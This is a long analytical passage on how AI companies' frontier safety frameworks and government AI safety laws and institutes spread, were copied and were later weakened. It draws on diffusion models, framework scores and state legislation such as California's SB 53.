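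*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

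| Area | Best practice among the twelve | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risk | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 39% | 17% |

If companies freely copied the best parts of one another's policies, their scores should approach the level in the middle column. The gap is widest in governance, where copying ought to be easiest. Appointing an executive to be responsible for risk needs no scientific breakthrough, yet only Anthropic documents such a role in detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks score zero on internal audit. Twelve companies adopted frameworks within seventeen months, but many of the practices in the best frameworks have not spread to other companies.

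Some of this gap is inevitable, because the best of twelve scores on each criterion will exceed the median even if the companies differ only at random. The scoring also involves judgement, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are natural in such a young field. Repeating the exercise would be more informative, because a median rising towards 54% would be evidence that practices were spreading between companies.

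### Weakened pledges

Since 17 February 2025, no new company has appeared in METR's list or Zhu's collection, but seven of the twelve companies have issued a total of 17 new versions of their documents. The adoption curve is therefore flat over this period, even though the companies' commitments changed considerably.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. The changes, which Zhu's collection makes it possible to date, took different forms:

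- OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI announced this in its list of changes. The company must first establish that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. It also removed a number from a threshold. AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate became progress substantially accelerating from historical rates. The company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".
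- Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, removed its promise to pause regardless of what others do. The company explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and moved the rest into recommendations for the whole industry. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
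- Meta's second version, from April 2026, changed the response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", as its own list of changes records. The mitigations have to reduce the risk to a moderate level.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* included a reply from Mistral, which had received a failing grade and argued that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the controls they need. The article included no response from the four companies that had weakened their pledges. It also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

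Zhu compared texts instead of relying on expert opinion, and his results support the same conclusion. He traced about 540 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of these, 230 became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document, and about 76 became stronger. Counted this way, weakenings made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, and still 67% when he left out Anthropic.

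This does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the same revisions added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 version. New and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the weakened ones. But counting commitments cannot show whether a framework became weaker, because a promise to pause development matters more than a promise to review a document every year. Zhu also traced only one of the five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text, and 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same in that one, so the average revision probably changes less than his figures suggest. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu.

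Companies often leave changes to their safety frameworks out of their public explanations. When a company published an account of its revision, the account did not reveal the specific change for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The new text still covered models that exceed the abilities of existing frontier models, but no longer covered models that only match them.

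The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their models, also declined in 2025 after improving at first. Among the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both late 2025 and mid-2026, four received a lower grade and only Meta received a higher one. These scores and grades can change when the questions or reviewers change, so they are weaker evidence of dis-adoption than a company's deletion of a written promise.

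### Equations that can turn back

The logistic and Bass models, and the SI model (an epidemic model without recovery), assume that adopters never leave, so adoption can only rise or stay level. They can describe the number of companies with a framework, which has never fallen, but not the number with an unconditional promise to pause, because that number has fallen.

The SIS model allows companies to drop a practice, but with constant rates it doesn't explain a rise followed by a fall. Starting from a few adopters, the share of companies following the practice climbs to a plateau and stays there. No equation in which the rate of change depends only on the current share can produce a rise and then a fall, because the share would have to go up through some value and later come down through it, and the equation allows only one direction at each value. In a random version, the share can dip by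 chance in a small group, but that version would also predict that companies soon take the pledge up again. A modeller could raise the rate of dropping out in 2025, but then whatever raised the rate would explain the fall.

A game in which each company's choice depends on its rivals comes closer to what the documents describe. Suppose a company gains b from keeping a pledge, through public trust or lower risk, and would lose c to its competitors if none of them kept it. If a share x of its rivals keep the pledge, the net gain is:

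b − c(1 − x)

The company keeps its pledge as long as x, the share of its rivals that keep theirs, is at least 1 − b/c. With b = 2 and c = 5, that share is 60%. If fiercer competition raises c to 10, it becomes 80%, so the pledge collapses in a group where 70% keep it, even though nobody's attitude to safety has changed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same pressure in words: rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, so voluntary commitments tend to erode.

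The threshold cascade described earlier can also run backwards. Suppose twenty laboratories with thresholds from 0 to 19 have all adopted a practice, and the one with threshold 0 gives it up. The laboratory with threshold 19 now sees only 18 other adopters and drops out. The one with threshold 18 then sees only 17, and the process continues until none still follows the practice. The SIS model has no such effect, because one laboratory's exit doesn't make another more likely to leave.

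The dates don't fit a cascade that began with Anthropic's third version, although one of the index's reviewers described something similar, judging that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI had added its clause about competitors ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind five months earlier. Only Meta's change came afterwards, six weeks later, which is a short time to react and rewrite a long document. In October 2024 Anthropic had already softened its promise to pause, but its list of changes didn't mention this, and there is no evidence that rivals noticed.

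Companies may also have weakened their pledges because the pledges were becoming harder to keep. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability requires no sacrifice while models are far below that level, but a large one once they come close. Anthropic gave this as part of its explanation, saying it wanted to restructure its policy before its models reached the higher levels. Companies would all face this pressure at around the same time, so their pledges could weaken together even if none of them copied another.

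Unlike SIS, the game predicts that companies would accept limits if enough rivals did too. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute notes that each attached heavy conditions, requiring several well-funded companies in several countries to stop together on terms that others could verify. Companies in the game would behave this way if x were below their threshold, but so would companies that wanted to appear cautious and expected the conditions never to be met.

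### How much the laboratories copied one another

The twelve frameworks are too similar to have all been developed independently. OpenAI's first version rated risks in "tracked" categories as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published a framework fourteen months later that rates "tracked" capabilities on the same four levels. Google DeepMind uses the term "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds". Most of the frameworks also focus on the same few dangers, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks.

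However, shared wording can come from a shared source. Security engineers had long rated software flaws as low, medium, high or critical. Every signatory to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds and explain what it would do on reaching them. METR has published example frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, has published a list of components. A company that followed these templates would produce a document much like its rivals' without having read theirs. This evidence supports the view that companies copied content, but it can't establish who copied whom.

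Safety practices may also spread through hiring, since someone who helped write one company's policy could write the next company's too. Testing this would require the authors' names and job histories, which most of the documents don't provide.

The clauses about competitors are the most direct evidence of influence, because the companies state that a rival's conduct could change their own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. If two companies each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the accepted risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases. OpenAI's conditions would prevent this if the company kept to them, because they require its safeguards to remain better than the other developer's. But the conditions would still let OpenAI's standards fall to just above those of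 the least careful developer.

These clauses state what a company may do, and nobody has yet shown that one has changed a release. Researchers could use Zhu's collection to look for influence in the policies themselves. If companies follow one another's announcements, they should be more likely to weaken a commitment after a rival has openly weakened a similar one than after a rival has done so without announcing it. If rising costs or a change in politics explain the weakening, the announcement should make little difference. Only seven companies are revising their frameworks, so a clear answer would take several more years of revisions.

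### Published policy and actual practice

A company can adopt a practice before it publishes a policy. In 2024, Meta assessed whether its Llama 3 models could help with biological weapons, months before it published its framework in February 2025. Using the framework's date would put Meta's adoption of this testing too late. A curve based on frameworks can therefore show a sudden jump even if the testing behind them spread gradually.

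Companies without a framework may do some of the same work. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have signed Chinese commitments to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk fields. Alibaba and Z.ai both ranked above xAI in the 2026 index, although xAI has a framework and they do not. That ranking includes matters that frameworks hardly cover, such as harmful images. On risk assessment alone, xAI received a D− and Alibaba and Z.ai each received an F, so having a framework went with only slightly better testing.

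There is some evidence that companies act on their policies. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. Frameworks prescribe this kind of response. All three companies wrote theirs before the Seoul deadline, which may mean that they took the idea more seriously than companies that published in the final week, or only that they had the most capable models and reached the thresholds first.

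None of the nine companies in the index had run a trial measuring how much its current flagship model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing one of its systems only after a period of broad use inside the company, too late to prevent any harm from that use. The index's reviewers relied mainly on public information and had to assume that official reports were true. For example, eleven of the twelve frameworks promise to protect model weights, but the reviewers could not assess how well companies do this because companies rarely disclose it.

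## Laws and institutes: the spread of safety rules between governments

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, but it has to follow a law until a government changes it. Political scientists study how laws and other public policies spread between governments, which they call policy diffusion. Much of their research covers the American states, which have similar powers and keep good records.

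### How researchers study the spread of policies

Researchers distinguish four main mechanisms by which rules spread between governments. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) applies them to governments' public lists of their own AI systems.

- Learning: a government watches how a policy works elsewhere, then copies, changes or avoids it.
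- Competition: a government responds to a rival, for instance by dropping a rule that might drive companies away.
- Emulation: a government adopts a policy because respected governments have it, whether or not it works.
- Coercion: a more powerful government or organisation uses threats or rewards.

Governments can also write similar rules without influencing one another, because they face similar problems.

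To separate outside influence from a government's own reasons, researchers often use event-history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought to this field in 1990. It estimates the chance, h, that a government without the policy adopts it in a given year:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = a + bN + cX

N is the share of neighbours that have already adopted, and X is one of the government's own traits, such as income, though most studies include many. Each government adds one observation a year, coded 0 until the year it adopts and 1 in that year, and then leaves the data. As in the Bass model, the chance of adopting can rise with earlier adoptions, but it also depends on the government's own traits, as in a rank model.

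Berry and Berry studied state lotteries, which 27 states had adopted by 1986. States were more likely to start one if their neighbours had, and if their finances were poor. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, fitted a similar model to lottery data up to 2013, and b, the estimated effect of neighbours, settled at around 3. With that value, a state that has a 2% chance of adopting a lottery in a given year when no neighbour has one would have an 8% chance when half of them do and a 29% chance when all do. These figures measure neighbours' influence only if the model accounts for the traits that make neighbouring states alike.

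### Safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first two on 1 and 2 November 2023, during the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

| Government | Institute announced or opened | Nearby international meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | None |
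| Singapore | May 2024 | Seoul summit, same week |
| Canada | 12 November 2024 | San Francisco, eight days later |
| South Korea | 27 November 2024 | San Francisco, six days earlier |
| India | 30 January 2025 | Paris summit, eleven days later |
| France | 31 January 2025 | Paris summit, ten days later |

Five of these six dates fall within two weeks of a meeting. Such periods make up less than a fifth of the time between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so about one date would be expected to fall in them by chance. As with the company frameworks, the summit calendar predicts the timing better than an imitation rate does. Emulation may still explain why governments chose to announce an institute rather than something else.

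The San Francisco meeting launched an international network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are American allies, but a network's founders choose whom to invite, so this is poor evidence that institutes spread through alliances. Australia, France and Kenya also joined before they had an institute, and Australia announced one in November 2025.

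Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stopped working on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and the network changed its name in December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* connects the renamings to a wider political shift away from safety. But CAISI expanded its testing in 2026, when it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher who counted institutes by name would therefore record governments as abandoning the practice while testing was growing.

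### Binding rules for developers

Governments have also begun to impose legal duties on AI developers.

| Rule | Adopted | Duties began or begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| South Korea's AI framework act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| China's labelling rules for AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents | September 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
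| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

*The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, gives the signing dates of the two state laws, and AI Law Tracker gives the date for New York's duties. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a law on frontier models. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still named only these three states.

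The order in which governments acted depends on whether a researcher uses the date a law was adopted or the date its duties began. South Korea adopted its act nine months before California did, but its duties began three weeks after California's.

The rules also cover different things. China's rules require companies to label AI-generated content and require network operators to report serious security incidents, but they do not require plans for catastrophes. South Korea's act supports the AI industry and imposes duties, including managing the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

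The EU places its strictest duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Act describes these duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Companies that sign the code agree to outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

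California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York generally allows 72 hours for reports, and Illinois goes further by requiring audits by an independent third party.

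### What a handful of laws can support

Few researchers have fitted a diffusion model to AI laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) applied event-history analysis to 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. States with larger economies or full Democratic control of government were more likely to adopt them, but the evidence for both patterns was weaker. Adoption by neighbouring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference.

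The model has about fifteen explanatory variables for at most 27 adoptions, too many for reliable estimates. It uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so anything else that changed nationally over those few years could have produced the inflation result, as with advertising in the tetracycline study. Many of the laws promoted the AI industry or set up studies of AI's effects on jobs, so even a reliable result might not apply to safety rules.

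Mallinson and Jansa show how unstable such estimates can be. They refitted a model to each of 83 policies as adoptions accumulated, using only policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. The estimated effect of neighbours changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted, and its statistical significance often kept changing after that. The effect was significant at some stage for only 22 of the 83 policies. Mallinson had earlier found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but this pattern disappeared when he added later adoptions.

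Mallinson and Jansa report that, as peer reviewers, they sometimes see studies based on 8 to 12 adoptions. Samples this small can reveal little. Suppose that in half of the cases where a state could adopt, a neighbour already has, and that this doubles the state's chance of adopting. On average, eight of 12 adoptions would then come from states with such a neighbour. A significant result at the 5% level would require at least ten, which would happen only 18% of the time. Even a study of 42 adoptions would detect the effect only slightly more than half the time.

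Event-history analysis cannot give a usable estimate of b, the effect of neighbours' adoption, from the three state laws on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois do not border one another, so no state adopted after a neighbour had. The best-fitting b would therefore be infinitely negative, implying that a state cannot adopt once a neighbour has.

Other patterns are hard to interpret too. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three states, which would happen about 2% of the time if three states were chosen at random. All three are also among the six most populous states, which would happen about 0.1% of the time. Anyone who looks for shared traits after seeing the list will find some, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of party from that of population.

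More data may not make the results useful for forecasting. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) notes that most policy-diffusion research describes the past, and that studies of single policies reveal little about what drives diffusion in general. A few cases can still support narrower findings, such as whether adoptions cluster around a deadline and which wording one law took from another.

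### Who copied whom

The state laws on frontier models grew out of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on computing providers and auditors. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with the much narrower SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reducing the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

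The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the focus on transparency in that year's state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047. It looks like lawmakers learned from that controversy what could pass. SB 1047 never took effect, so they could not learn from it whether its rules worked.

The wording of the bills is clearer evidence of copying than their dates. CSIS reports that most of the earlier bills defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths. California lowered the figure to 50, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill then used the same number. New York also adopted California's revenue threshold and its inclusion of models that escape human control. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as bringing New York "neatly into alignment with California".

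An event-history model could mistake which state influenced the other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. A researcher who dated adoption by the legislature's vote would code New York as the leader, although much of the RAISE Act's final text came from California.

Legal text can also stay in use after its source is revoked. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remains in most of the state bills.

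Such close copying seems unusual among AI bills. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* compared the texts of state AI bills and found only limited reuse of language between states from one session to the next, which it calls "cautious or selective diffusion". The ACLU (2026) also compared texts and traced some bills to model bills written by outsiders, including one from the software company Workday. When two states use the same model bill, one can appear to have copied the other.

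CSIS argues that American and European AI rules evolved together. It doubts that American states simply copied the EU, partly because Biden's order influenced both. The rules may also be similar because the same few companies lobbied on all of them and some of the same experts advised on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's code. A map of borders, trade or alliances would not show these shared influences.

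For most of the late twentieth century, American states tended to adopt policies after their neighbours did, but since 2000 shared party control has predicted adoption better. The three frontier AI laws fit the newer pattern. Too few countries have comparable laws to test whether trading partners or allies adopt them together.

### Laws that reach beyond their borders

A law can change what companies do in places whose governments have not adopted it. The political scientist David Vogel described a California effect, named after the state's strict vehicle emissions standards, which influenced cars and rules elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the global reach of European rules the Brussels effect. Companies follow one government's rule everywhere if its market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product would cost more. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's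 *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the three state laws everywhere, as many companies did with the EU's data protection law.

Some duties cross borders more easily than others. A framework that a developer posts online to comply with SB 53 can be read anywhere, and customers in Brazil often use the same model that was tested for European regulators. But incident reports go only to the authorities that require them.

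Counts of laws can understate the spread of a practice. Suppose ten developers sell in fifty countries, and one country's law leads all ten to test their models. The rule has been adopted by 2% of governments, but all the developers follow it. If the other 49 countries then passed the same law, the share of governments would rise to 100%, but no developer would change what it does.

It is harder to show that SB 53 has had such an effect. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, and all twelve companies with a published framework had one before Newsom signed the law. The law may mainly affect dis-adoption. Large developers now have to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it. A change like Meta's unannounced revision of March 2025 might now break the law.

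Thresholds based on computing power also limit the laws' reach. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with less computing power than both the European and the American thresholds. The EU's AI Office can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Without such exceptions, the rules may not cover developers that reach a dangerous capability later and with less computing power.

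### Repeal, delay and pre-emption

Standard event-history models remove a government from the data once it adopts a law, so they omit any later delay or repeal. Such a model would record only Colorado's 2024 adoption of an act on discrimination by AI systems. The act's duties were due to begin in February 2026, but lawmakers later delayed them until June. On 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed the act and replaced it with one whose duties begin in January 2027.

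Public records can miss such changes too. In July 2026, AI Law Tracker still listed the old Colorado act as enacted. That month the Trump administration cited the same act in a proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

A model that allowed for these events would let governments move between four states: no law, a law not yet in force, a law in force, and a weakened or repealed law. Each move would have its own rate, as in the SIS model.

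Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, can remove many adopters at once. SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Congress has considered doing the same to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and the Institute for Family Studies counts two failed attempts by March 2026.

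President Trump also tried coercion, signing an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws his administration considered onerous. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with helping to weaken laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. There may have been other causes, since governors had already blocked some broad AI bills as too burdensome for the industry (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. When Illinois followed, Governor JB Pritzker argued that Congress should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

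An average forecast is misleading when Congress might pre-empt state laws. Suppose three states have a law, 5% of the remaining states adopt it each year, and Congress has a 20% chance each year of overriding all the state laws. After three years, about ten states would have the law if Congress had not acted, and none would if it had. The average is about five, which is an unlikely outcome.

The count of state laws could also fall to zero if either of two draft bills in Congress became law, even though developers across the country would have new safety duties. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would turn the three states' approach into federal law, with CAISI licensing the auditors. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Stan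 (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models.
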